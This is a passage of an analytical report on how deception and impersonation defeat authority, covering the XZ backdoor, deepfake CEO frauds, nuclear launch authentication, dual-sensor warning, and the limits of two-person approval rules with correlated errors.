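Lasse Collin was in practice the only maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened from public emails and code. In late 2021 an account called Jia Tan began contributing useful fixes. The following spring, other accounts complained about slow progress and urged Collin to appoint another maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. By early 2023 Tan could publish releases, and a year later two new versions contained a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker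 to run commands on affected servers.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux, which distributors use to try out software before sending it to most users.

Over more than a year, the attacker manipulated Collin into sharing his authority with someone who later misused it. The attacker did not trick him into approving the backdoor itself. The emails are public, so their contents are beyond dispute, but Tan's identity remains unknown. The complaining accounts left almost no other trace online, which strongly suggests that they belonged to the same operation. Nothing suggests that the attackers used AI.

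Others have tried similar pressure. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, reported a series of suspicious emails whose senders asked to become maintainers of a popular project. The foundation gave none of the senders access.

A quicker deception worked in September 2025, when attackers used a fake security email to fool a volunteer maintainer of small JavaScript packages with over two billion combined weekly downloads. They then published versions designed to steal cryptocurrency. Developers noticed within hours, which kept the harm small, and the thieves seem to have made very little.

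The XZ attacker had to do more than a year of useful work to earn Collin's trust. AI could do much of that work cheaply and for many projects at once.

A maintainer of a widely used component comes close to being a single point of authority. Distributors' testing is the main limit on that authority, because it gives others time to find a fault before most computers receive the new version. Even if a backdoor got through, somebody would still have to use it to cause a catastrophe.

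### What gave the fakes away

| Case | Request | Outcome | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | 15 payments | $25.6 million sent | A check with head office, after the payments |
| Ferrari, 2024 | A currency transaction | Failed | A question about a book |
| Cardin, 2024 | Political opinions | Cardin ended the call | Out-of-character questions |
| Singapore firm, 2025 | Two payments | First payment sent, then frozen or seized | The second request |
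| Wiles, 2025 | A pardon list and cash | No confirmed success | Odd questions, unfamiliar style and wrong number |
| Rubio, 2025 | Contact on Signal | Failed, according to an official | Not public |

People mostly caught these fakes because of what the impostor said or asked for. Only the Ferrari executive is known to have noticed a flaw in the voice, and he still had to ask a question to be sure. This fits the experimental finding that listeners are poor at recognising cloned voices. It also supports the idea that knowing someone well helps, since a stranger could not have known about Vigna's book or how Wiles normally writes. But the support is limited, because people who knew the boss well and noticed nothing would have had nothing to report.

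Most of the impostors also used a channel outside the organisation's normal systems, such as WhatsApp, Signal or an unfamiliar number, so they were easier to expose by calling the real person on a known number. Those who wanted payments from companies usually demanded secrecy as well. This works for fraud because a confidential acquisition is a normal reason not to tell colleagues, and nobody else may notice the missing money for days. Secrecy would be much harder to impose on a grid operator, who works beside other people and has to warn neighbouring companies about dangerous actions. An AI engineer asked to copy a model's weights for a confidential project is more like Arup's employee, because the request comes with a plausible reason for secrecy.

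In nearly all the successful attempts, fraudsters stole money by giving an order or making a request in someone else's name to a person with the power to pay. None of the impostors is known to have asked for a nuclear launch, a blackout or a model's weights. The thefts are weak evidence of how easily an impostor could get any of those, because moving money is part of an accounts employee's ordinary work.

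### How much is missing from the record

Greig believes that frauds like Arup's are more common than most people realise. Companies have reasons to hide both successful and failed frauds, but failed ones are more likely to go unrecorded, because an employee who hangs up on an impostor has no loss to report to the police or an insurer.

An invented example shows how much uneven disclosure could distort the apparent success rate. Suppose the public knows of ten successful attempts and ten failures. If victims disclose half of all successes but only one failure in 20, the real totals are 20 successes and 200 failures. The real success rate is then about 9%, compared with 50% among the known cases.

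Estimates of the total amount of deepfake fraud are not much help. Palmer cites an analysis by the privacy software company Surfshark that puts losses at over $1 billion in 2025, up from $35 million in 2020. Hong Kong's police, who began counting deepfake frauds separately in 2023, had recorded only three by the end of May 2024. The two figures cover different places and periods. Totals like Surfshark's also depend on deciding which frauds involved AI, and even investigators often can't tell.

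There is no publicly known case of AI-generated deception leading one person to take a catastrophic action. This is some reassurance about everyday attempts, which criminals have been making for years. It is less reassuring about a hostile state that is saving its best deception for a crisis, and governments might well keep a near miss secret.

A lie told without AI contributed to a catastrophe, the invasion of Iraq. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003, weeks before the invasion. The defector admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. He was one source among several, and the Bush administration had other reasons for war, so the invasion might have happened anyway. He also never had to imitate anyone, and his story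 passed through two countries' intelligence services over several years, while doubts about him were raised.

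## What authentication and verification can prove

Curveball was a real defector, so confirming his identity would not have exposed his lie. But most of the frauds on companies depended on someone pretending to be the boss, and good identity checks would have stopped many of them.

### How a message can show where it came from

One method uses a secret that only the sender and receiver know. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains it with a toy example. A commander can order an attack on Russia or China by sending a subordinate a number from 0 to 999. The two have secretly agreed that a genuine number leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337, and that even numbers mean Russia and odd numbers mean China. So 12 and 686 mean Russia, 349 means China, and every other number is fake. A forger who knows the scheme but not the secret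 has a 1 in 337 chance of guessing the right remainder.

This scheme protects the message's origin better than its contents. An enemy who intercepts the number 12 and knows it means Russia can add 337 and send the missiles to China instead, because the remainder is still 12. Giving each order its own secret remainder would fix this. Real systems calculate a much longer code from the whole message, so changing any part of the message makes the code wrong. With a 128-bit code, a common length, a single guess has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right.

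A digital signature needs no shared secret. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to calculate a signature from the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to make a new one. Phones use signatures to confirm that an update came from the manufacturer.

Both methods show that the sender had the right secret or key and that nobody has altered the message since, but not that the message is true or wise. For example, the update that crashed millions of computers in 2024 was a genuine CrowdStrike update.

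### The president's card and the crews' sealed codes

Knight-Boyle explains that the code on the US president's card, popularly called "the nuclear codes", only proves who is calling and cannot unlock or launch anything. Launch crews separately check the launch message against codes on their own sealed cards.

Someone who could imitate the president's voice perfectly would still need the code on the president's card, and someone who could broadcast to the missile crews would need the codes that match their sealed cards. The length of these codes is not public, so outsiders can't calculate the odds of guessing one, but AI that imitates people doesn't improve those odds. A forged launch order is therefore one of the less plausible ways to start a nuclear war.

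If forged intelligence convinced a president that an enemy was about to attack, the authentication codes would not stop the president's order, because every code would match. Feaver told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that people lower down presume an order is legal if it comes through the chain of command, so matching codes give them even less reason to doubt it.

A lost card is a smaller problem than it sounds, because a stranger who found it would still have to reach the command centre and pass for the president. Knight-Boyle also reports that after Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI later found it in a hospital bin. The greater danger was that Reagan might have been unable to prove who he was.

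Some of these stories may be incomplete. The code is reportedly generated daily, but if presidents received a new card every day, Clinton's should not have been missing for months before anyone noticed.

### Stolen logins and skipped checks

Authentication stops forged orders only while the credentials stay secret. In January 2016, thieves obtained the logins of two officials at Bangladesh's central bank, according to TBS Graduates' *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*. On 4 February they used stolen credentials to send 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held the bank's dollars. The orders went through SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another instructions. According to a US legal complaint quoted in PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*, the thieves also used malware to interfere with the bank's records of the messages and hide the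 evidence.

*Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, gives the sums requested, paid and recovered. The amounts blocked and still missing follow from these figures by subtraction.

| | Millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| Requested | 951 |
| Blocked | 850 |
| Paid | 101 |
| Sent to Sri Lanka and returned | 20 |
| Sent to the Philippines | 81 |
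| Recovered from the Philippines | About 18 |
| Still missing | About 63 |

Checks on the payments themselves, rather than authentication, saved most of the money. The New York Fed told Fortune (2016) that it had blocked 30 of the orders for a sanctions review and suspected fraud only afterwards. A Sri Lankan bank thought its $20 million payment looked too large for the country, and Deutsche Bank, which was routing the money, stopped it because of a spelling mistake. A person close to Bangladesh Bank told Fortune that the four other payments should also have looked odd, because they went to individuals, whom the bank rarely paid. That person had a reason to blame New York, but the point is fair, because asking whether a payment made sense could expose a fraud that a valid login had concealed.

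A strong password gives little protection if a help desk will replace it for an impostor over the phone. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, claimed in a 2025 lawsuit that its IT contractor Cognizant had given a caller an employee's password without checking who was calling. Clorox blamed this for a damaging 2023 cyberattack and sought $380 million. Cognizant denied responsibility, saying that Clorox had hired it for only a narrow range of help-desk work.

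People may also skip a check because the person asking seems to outrank them. In an experiment Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966, an unknown "doctor" phoned 22 nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug, which was actually a harmless substitute. Hospital rules forbade taking such orders by phone, but 21 of the nurses started to obey before an observer stopped them. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. An employer can make checking easier by requiring it of everyone, so that an employee who questions the boss's identity is just following a rule.

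People can skip checks out of habit, even when they have no reason to avoid them. In 2007, staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber by mistake. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists the checks that should have caught the error. The handlers' schedule was out of date, and the ground crew neither waited for the inspection nor looked through the small windows that showed whether the warheads were real. The control centre did not check the missiles' identification numbers, and the navigator did not inspect the wing that carried the live ones. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours.

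If each of five people independently missed an error one time in ten, all five would miss it once in 100,000 times. At Minot, the staff had replaced the official procedure with an informal one, so their failures were not independent.

### Call-backs, code words and signed images

The simplest defence against an imitated boss is to hang up and call the real one on a number in the company directory. The call works however good the fake is, unless the impostor also controls the real boss's phone. *How CPAs can combat the rising threat of deepfake fraud*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes an employee in Shaanxi, China, who sent $258,000 because of a deepfake video of the boss. A call to the real boss then exposed the fraud. Police froze much of the money, but calling first would have prevented the loss.

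A call-back fails if the deceiver supplied the number, as the fake lawyers did in the $129 million fraud case. It also fails if the real boss believes the false story, because the boss will then confirm the order.

A code word is a shared secret that people can use in conversation. It stops strangers but not someone who has overheard it, and using the same word for every call gives an eavesdropper many chances to learn it. A question about a shared experience can be safer. The Ferrari executive's question about a book worked like a single-use code word that didn't have to be agreed in advance. The Journal of Accountancy recommends code words and personal questions but gives no figures on how often they work.

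The best measurements come from online accounts. In 2019, Google reported that requiring a code sent by text message had blocked 76% of targeted attempts to take over its users' accounts, and a prompt on the user's own phone had blocked 90%. None of the users who relied only on physical security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. Google sells such keys, so it had an interest in this result, but there is a good technical reason for it. The key responds only to the genuine website, whereas a person can be talked into reading out a code. These figures cover only logins, so they are weak evidence of how often an employee would call a boss back to check a request.

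Under a standard called C2PA, a camera or editing program can also attach a signed record to an image, showing where it came from and how someone has changed it. A valid record makes it hard to pass off an altered photograph as untouched. But most images have no record, and an image without one may still be genuine. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only one gave viewers any indication that it was artificial.

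The signing device can also be flawed. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for its signed photographs after a user found that one of its cameras would sign an image it had not taken. Even a reliable record of a photograph's origin cannot show whether the people in it were acting, so a photograph of a staged atrocity could be correctly signed and still mislead.

### Two kinds of sensor

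Verification needs a source that the deceiver does not control. For missile warnings, the United States looks for agreement between two kinds of sensor, a practice called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and ground radars later track the missile. Other sources of heat can resemble a launch in satellite data, but they would not produce the radar echoes of a missile heading for North America. Both systems could make mistakes, but they are unlikely to make the same one at the same time.

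A third kind of sensor detects nuclear explosions. According to War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a flash at the end of a missile's track shows that an attack is nuclear. That is excellent evidence, but it comes only after a warhead has exploded.

Fake videos and recordings cannot affect either kind of sensor, but it is less clear that the practice of confirming an attack with both restrains the president. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe confirmation by two sources as a US requirement before retaliation, but Knight-Boyle notes that a president under pressure might order a launch before the radars have reported anything.

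Sensors that work differently can still send their data through the same computers. Early on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), found that the sensors had detected nothing and that a faulty chip at NORAD was putting the digit 2 at random into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

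Officers realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The feeds directly from the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. A deceiver would try to make the numbers plausible and show every command post the same attack. In November 1979, someone had accidentally put data from a simulated attack into NORAD's live computer system. Such data are more dangerous than random digits because they are designed to resemble an attack. The National Security Archive says that reports of this false alarm worried Soviet leaders enough that they complained to Washington.

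Before June 1980, NORAD's staff could not see what their system was sending to the other command posts. Afterwards they got a display that showed it. Strategic Air Command also told its duty officers to compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting bomber crews.

A shared fault can make two sensors much more likely to give false alarms at the same time. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100 weeks. If their errors are independent, both will give false alarms in 1 of every 10,000 weeks. But if a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a fault in shared processing, both will do so in about 1 of every 930 weeks, almost 11 times as often.

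*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored 2011 manual on missile warning. One system warns US leaders of an attack on North America and has to be nearly free of errors. Another warns forces overseas about shorter-range missiles and is allowed more false alarms in return for speed. The two systems share satellites and a control station, so Hayes warns that a fault or cyberattack there could affect both. According to the manual, false reports "can never be eliminated". The military may have replaced some of this equipment since 2011.

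AI could make the sensors less independent in practice. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) describes an imagined warning officer whose new software reports an attack but no longer shows the raw data, so the officer can't do what the officers did in 1980. Richter and Tom see a similar danger in China, where military researchers want to merge data from many sensors into one quick verdict. Merging can reduce random errors, but it can also make it hard to tell whether two sensors agreed. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm rule requiring two separate sources, but they rely mainly on technical papers and military writing, and say no outsider can be highly confident about it.

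### Looking for a second source elsewhere

Electric grids come closest to having an equivalent, because electricity obeys physical laws that a deceiver cannot change. If meters show 500 megawatts flowing into a substation and only 450 flowing out, at least one reading is wrong or some of the outflow isn't being metered. Control-room software makes thousands of such comparisons. An operator can also check the grid's frequency, which is nearly the same across a whole connected network and can be measured at any wall socket. If a caller claims that several large power stations have just failed but the frequency is steady, the claim is probably false.

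These checks have limits. In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed mathematically that an attacker who knew a grid's layout and controlled enough of its meters could make false readings consistent with one another. To detect them, operators would need measurements from other meters, such as a neighbouring company's. Operators also can't use meters to check some claims about the future, such as a false warning that saboteurs will attack a substation in ten minutes.

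Political intelligence has a weaker equivalent, in which analysts compare intercepted conversations, human sources and satellite images, which a deceiver would have to fake in different ways. Preparations for war also leave physical traces, such as troops near a border or submarines leaving port. But no sensor measures intentions, and a country whose missiles are always ready can attack with few visible preparations. When several agencies repeat a report from one source, analysts also have to count it as one source.

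Companies often have a good second source and fail to use it. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in bank accounts in Asia. Its auditors, EY, reportedly relied for years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank that supposedly held the money. In June 2020 two Philippine banks said documents in their names were false, and Wirecard collapsed within days. An AI company could ask a second team to repeat a safety test instead of relying on a report of the result. The second team would need its own copy of the test data, because tampered data could mislead both teams. But the company would have no comparable way to check a rumour about a rival's secret plans.

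### Waiting for proof of an attack

Even a good second source doesn't help if the decision has to be made before anyone can consult it. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, James Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposes a way to give the president more time. He argues that a president who receives a warning now sees only two choices, to launch at once or do nothing. Either could be disastrous, because the president might launch in response to a false warning or fail to answer a real attack.

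Under his "decide under attack" option, the president could order a retaliation to begin a few hours later. Submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles would carry it out. If the warning proved false, the president could cancel the order before anything was launched. If the attack was real and killed the president, the retaliation would go ahead. The president could still launch immediately if certain the attack was real.

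The main objection to waiting is that the forces or leaders might not survive. Winnefeld accepts that even a small nuclear strike could threaten the command system, and that it would be very difficult to get a usable order from a dead president's successor. He therefore proposes that the president give the order before the warheads land. According to War on the Rocks, official US guidance still keeps the option of launching promptly, partly to discourage a surprise attack. The objection is strongest for a surprise attack, when, as Weaver noted, losing the land-based missiles would matter most.

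Some evidence suggests that enough weapons would survive. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of land-based missiles probably survived a first strike. They also cite an analysis finding that the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. Simulations cannot show how well communications would work after real nuclear explosions, so the evidence that weapons would survive is stronger than the evidence that leaders would.

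The delayed order also creates a new danger, because the strike goes ahead unless someone cancels it. Winnefeld considers this risk extremely small, since a mistaken strike would require a false warning, a presidential order, and the loss of either the president or the command system, all at the wrong moment. That is reasonable for accidents, but a deceiver could try to cause all three together. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might fake a signal across several systems and then cut communications. They argue that a false attack would leave other ways of communicating intact, and that there would be hours to use them. Requiring the forces to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded before carrying out the order would reduce the risk further, although faulty sensors might then prevent a justified retaliation.

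On balance, the proposal would make a false missile warning less dangerous, because no explosions would follow it. It would help much less against forged intelligence that an enemy plans to attack next week. A president who believed the forgery might want to strike first, and the absence of explosions would not show that the intelligence was false.

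## Whether a second person stops a deception

When one person might be fooled, an obvious remedy is to require a second person's agreement. A president who believes forged intelligence could still order a first strike under Winnefeld's plan, but a colleague with the power to refuse might notice the forgery. How likely that is depends heavily on where the colleague gets their information.

### What the rule requires

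The US Air Force calls its version of the two-person rule the two-person concept. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), it is meant to reduce and reveal any chance for someone acting alone to make a mistake with, or tamper with, a nuclear weapon, its launch system or a critical part. Each person must have a reliability certificate and the right training, be assigned to the task and know its safety rules. Each must also be able to "promptly detect" a wrong or unauthorised step, and has a duty to stop it immediately.

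This wording is more modest than the 2013 version, which aimed to ensure that a lone person "cannot" do such a thing (quoted in Wellerstein, *Two-man rule*, 2018). In Titan II missile silos, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both keys at once. This ensured that two people took part, but it didn't ensure that either would object to a bad order.

### From gold shipments to missiles

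*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a review written at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, traces the two-person rule to the protection of money and valuables about a century before nuclear weapons.

In 1855 a British railway company carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two different locks. It tried to keep the keys apart so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves stole the gold anyway, because railway employees helped them copy both keys in wax. One of the keys had been kept in an unlocked cupboard.

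In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed a vault. It complained that attendants often handled both the company's key and the customer's, sometimes out of the customer's sight. Its main concern was liability, since a company would want to show that it had not been careless if a customer claimed that something was missing. By 1914 a safe-deposit company could tell a court that opening a box took one key from its own staff and another from the customer.

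The customer was an excellent second person because they had good reason to watch the clerk and no reason to trust the clerk's word. Two colleagues who share a boss, a briefing and a deadline have much less reason to doubt each other.

Nuclear planners also considered dangerous individuals. A 1962 memorandum by Jerome Wiesner, John F. Kennedy's science adviser, listed four aims for coded locks on nuclear weapons in NATO countries. The first was protection against "an individual psychotic". The others concerned American control, unauthorised use by troops, and theft, and none of the four covered a sane, authorised person who had been deceived.

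### Valid orders and wise ones

A second person can check whether an order comes from someone entitled to give it, or whether carrying it out is a good idea. Most two-person rules in the nuclear chain of command require only the first check. The Air Force's instruction requires designers to treat targeting data from national command channels as valid on receipt, which is sensible for equipment because it can't judge a target. Missile crews likewise vote based on whether the launch message is authentic.

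The president may be subject to a similar check. Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon* reports that another official in the room, probably the defence secretary, must confirm that the person who read out the code is the president. If this account is right, the official could be completely sure of the president's identity without knowing whether someone had fooled the president.

### The arithmetic of agreement

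Suppose a lie fools each of two people with probability p, and nothing happens unless both agree to act. If their errors are independent, the lie fools both with probability p². But people who work together often make the same mistakes. The correlation r between their errors ranges from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if the two always go wrong together.

To include it, score each person 1 if the lie works on them and 0 if it doesn't. Each score has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The correlation adds r times that variance to the chance that both scores are 1:

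P(the lie fools both) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If p is 0.2, the chance that the lie fools both people is 4% when r is 0, 12% when r is 0.5, and 20% when r is 1. When r is 0.5, a lie that has fooled one person has a 60% chance of fooling the other.

Requiring two people also blocks more actions that should go ahead. If each wrongly refuses a needed action 5% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance is lower if their wrongful refusals tend to fall on the same occasions.

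| | Chance that a lie succeeds | Chance of blocking a needed action |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 20% | 5% |
| Two people, r = 0 | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two people, r = 0.5 | 12% | 7.4% |
| Two people, r = 1 | 20% | 5% |

A second person who always makes the same mistakes as the first therefore changes no decisions. At a correlation of 0.5, the rule has half the benefit it would have with independent errors and adds half as many wrongful refusals, but the delay is just as long.

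Whether requiring a second person is worthwhile depends on how common deception is and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 10 requests in every 1,000 are deceptive and the other 990 are needed. If the two people make errors independently, adding the second stops 1.6 more deceptions on average but blocks about 47 more needed actions. Ignoring delay, this reduces total harm only if a wrongful action does at least 29 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Starting a nuclear war by mistake easily meets that condition. Wrongly cutting off a district's electricity probably doesn't, because a refusal at the wrong moment could black out a whole region. It therefore makes sense to let one grid operator cut the power alone.

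### Three reviewers and one wrong idea

Nobody has measured how closely two people's errors correlate among missile officers or central bankers, but one experiment suggests that the correlation can be high. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight. When an automated aid gave an instruction that contradicted the other instruments, crews were just as likely to follow it as people working alone. Training people specifically about this error did reduce it.

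Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders shows how several people can share one error. On 11 August 2020 the bank meant to send them about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent the loan's entire principal, for a total of nearly $900 million. One employee of a contractor entered the payment, another checked it, and a senior Citibank manager gave final approval. The federal judge who tried the case found that staff had to fill in three fields on a screen to keep the principal inside the bank, but all three people believed one field was enough.

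The software warned that money would leave the bank, but didn't show how much. The manager expected the interest to leave, so the warning seemed normal. All the reviewers misunderstood the screen in the same way, so the second and third reviews added almost nothing. Displaying the total amount leaving the bank would probably have exposed the mistake.

A deceiver can create such a shared mistake on purpose. An employee who believes the lie will repeat it sincerely to the second approver, who is more likely to believe a trusted colleague than a stranger. The deceiver can also impersonate the second person. At Arup, the employee saw several apparent colleagues on the video call, and all of them were fake. An organisation therefore has to authenticate the second approver as carefully as the person making the request.

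### When an attacker knows both names

Pedersen describes two robberies in which criminals got past a pair of keyholders by threatening both of them. On 26 November 1983, six armed men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. Two guards held the keys to the vault, and each knew only part of its combination. An employee had given the robbers a key to the front door and told them who these guards were and how the alarm worked. The robbers poured flammable liquid over both guards, who gave in, and the robbers left with about three tons of gold.

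In December 2004, robbers seized the families of two officials at the Northern Bank in Belfast who both had keys to the vault. The officials went to work the next day as instructed, waited for their colleagues to leave, and let the robbers in. The robbers took £26.5 million. Police later arrested one of the officials on suspicion of conspiring with them, but he was acquitted.

Neither gang relied on deceiving the keyholders, but a deceiver could use the same information. Someone who knows who both approvers are can prepare a separate lie for each, based on what each already believes. AI reduces the work of preparing the second lie, though the two stories still have to be consistent if the approvers compare them. An organisation can make this harder by choosing the second approver at random, shortly before the decision.

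Some credit unions protect against coercion by having one employee enter the branch alone in the morning while another watches from outside. The watcher calls the police if the first employee doesn't come out and give an all-clear signal. An intruder waiting in the branch can threaten the person inside but cannot easily reach the one outside. Similarly, a deceiver has a harder time reaching a second approver who took no part in the original call or meeting.

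### The rule in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until the captain left the cockpit, then locked him out with a door designed to stop hijackers. With complete control of the aircraft, he flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Canada and the United States soon required two people in the cockpit at all times, and the European regulator, EASA, recommended the same. When one pilot stepped out, the second person was usually a flight attendant. An attendant could open the door to the captain but might not recognise a dangerous change to the controls until it was too late, so this would not count as a two-person rule by the Air Force's standard.

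European pilots objected that the rule let in people who could not fly and might have been vetted less thoroughly. In an EASA survey, where 86% of respondents were pilots, many said that the rule created more risk than it removed. At the end of 2016, EASA proposed letting each airline decide whether to keep it, and German airlines dropped it in 2017. The pilots' objection was reasonable, because each extra person with access to the cockpit could also misuse it, though pilots also had an obvious interest in rejecting a rule that implied they might be murderers.

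In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues more generally against relying on extra safeguards. Backups may share a hidden weakness, as Citibank's reviewers did. People may also check less when they know that someone else will check. And an organisation that feels well protected may take more risks. For example, a president who expected the defence secretary to catch any mistake might propose a strike on weaker evidence.

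Even a moderate drop in care can cancel the benefit of a second person. Suppose, as before, that a lie fools someone working alone 20% of the time. If relying on a partner raised that to 45% for each person, the lie would fool both about 20% of the time, even if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, a rise to 31% would be enough.

The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends rotating the members of two-person teams so that they do not grow complacent. Rotation would also make sense at an AI company that requires two-party approval for access to model weights, because someone who approves many routine requests may stop reading them.

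### Consent to a nuclear first strike

Several proposals would extend the rule to the US president. Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, suggested requiring two certificates before a nuclear first strike. The defence secretary would certify that the order was valid, meaning it came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could delegate this task. Betts and Waxman wanted to make the president deliberate, to give officers firm legal grounds for resisting an unreasonable order, and to stop a hacker or rogue aide from sending a false order.

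The Arms Control Association describes a proposal that would require the agreement of the vice president and the speaker of the House of Representatives. Other experts would require the president only to consult advisers, not to follow their advice.

The bill from Senator Markey and Representative Lieu would instead require Congress to declare war before a first strike. According to the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us' page *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), the Senate version went to the Foreign Relations Committee in January 2025; the page lists no vote. The bill has no Republican co-sponsors in either chamber, according to Resistbot's *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, a petition supporting it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

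In May 2026, Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war with Iran should alert civilian and military leaders to an increased nuclear risk. In late October, a campaigners' appeal, Back from the Brink's *Sign-on letter on Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026), accused the president of repeatedly threatening to use nuclear weapons after the midterm elections. More than 200 groups then asked Congress to prevent an attack, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026).

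Congress had already tried to end the war. In June the House voted 215–208 and the Senate 50–48 to order US troops out. But *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) points out that the resolution lacked the force of law, and the fighting continued. A rule requiring consent to a nuclear strike would have the same weakness unless it was legally binding and officers knew beforehand that they must not carry out an order without it.

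### Delay, deterrence and the exception for an attack

Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argues against requiring anyone else to consent to a president's launch order. Like other defenders of sole authority, Whitlark fears that delay would weaken deterrence. Whitlark thinks it unwise to require consent even from just two officials, though they could decide faster than Congress. Their formal consent may also be unnecessary, because defence officials and military lawyers already help to plan nuclear strikes. Whitlark would prefer that these officials discuss possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime and that leaders practise making the decision.

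Practice would be useful whether or not the law changes. The objection about speed is weaker, because Betts and Waxman's requirement would not apply while an enemy was attacking. According to *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law journal article, most proposals make a similar exception. The article's grounds for a rapid response include a chemical or biological attack and a conventional attack that threatens the country's existence.

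That exception largely answers Whitlark's objection, but it also helps a deceiver, who could remove the need for a second person's consent by convincing the president that an attack had begun. Covering more kinds of attack would give the deceiver more ways to fake one.

The Markey–Lieu bill handles this better because it would make officials answer a question of fact, which neither of Betts and Waxman's certificates requires. According to LegisTrack's brief summary, *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm a nuclear attack before the president could respond without Congress. But if they relied on the same warning display as the president, a false warning would probably fool them too. They would need to check the data from the sensors themselves, as officers did during the false alarm of June 1980.

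A pre-emptive strike, meant to stop an attack that seems about to begin, is the hardest case because a delay might be deadly, but the decision would also depend on intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Suppose a forged recording convinces the president that an enemy will launch tomorrow. Even though the intelligence was false, the defence secretary could truthfully certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general could truthfully certify that it was legal on the facts in the briefing.

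If an official judged whether the strike was wise after reading only the president's briefing, the correlation between the official's errors and the president's might be about 0.9, though that figure is a guess. With p still at 0.2, requiring the official's signature would reduce the forgery's chance of success only from 20% to 18.4%.

In practice the officials might do better than that. The defence secretary oversees several intelligence agencies and could ask how each one knew about the planned attack. Staff in two departments would see the evidence, and any of them might notice a flaw. But these benefits depend on officials taking time to ask questions, so an official who signed immediately would not provide them.

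The best choice of official also depends on which danger the rule is meant to prevent. A president can dismiss a defence secretary or attorney general, but not the speaker of the House, so the speaker would be a stronger check on a reckless president. If the president has been deceived, the official's political independence is much less useful than independent information, and the speaker would get most intelligence from the same executive agencies as the president.

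A binding requirement for a second person's consent to a first strike would still be worth having. It would make a reckless strike harder, and the delay would do little harm in most situations where no attack was under way. How well it protected against forged intelligence would depend on what the second person had to do before agreeing.

### Giving the second person a real chance to object

To stop a deception, the second person first needs evidence separate from the first person's. Pedersen reports that casinos have people from different departments confirm transfers of cash and chips. When staff count money, the two people are often a cashier and a state gaming official, who do not share a manager. In one account of the incident on the submarine B-59, the separation was physical, because Arkhipov could see the American signals from the conning tower while Savitsky was trying to get below.

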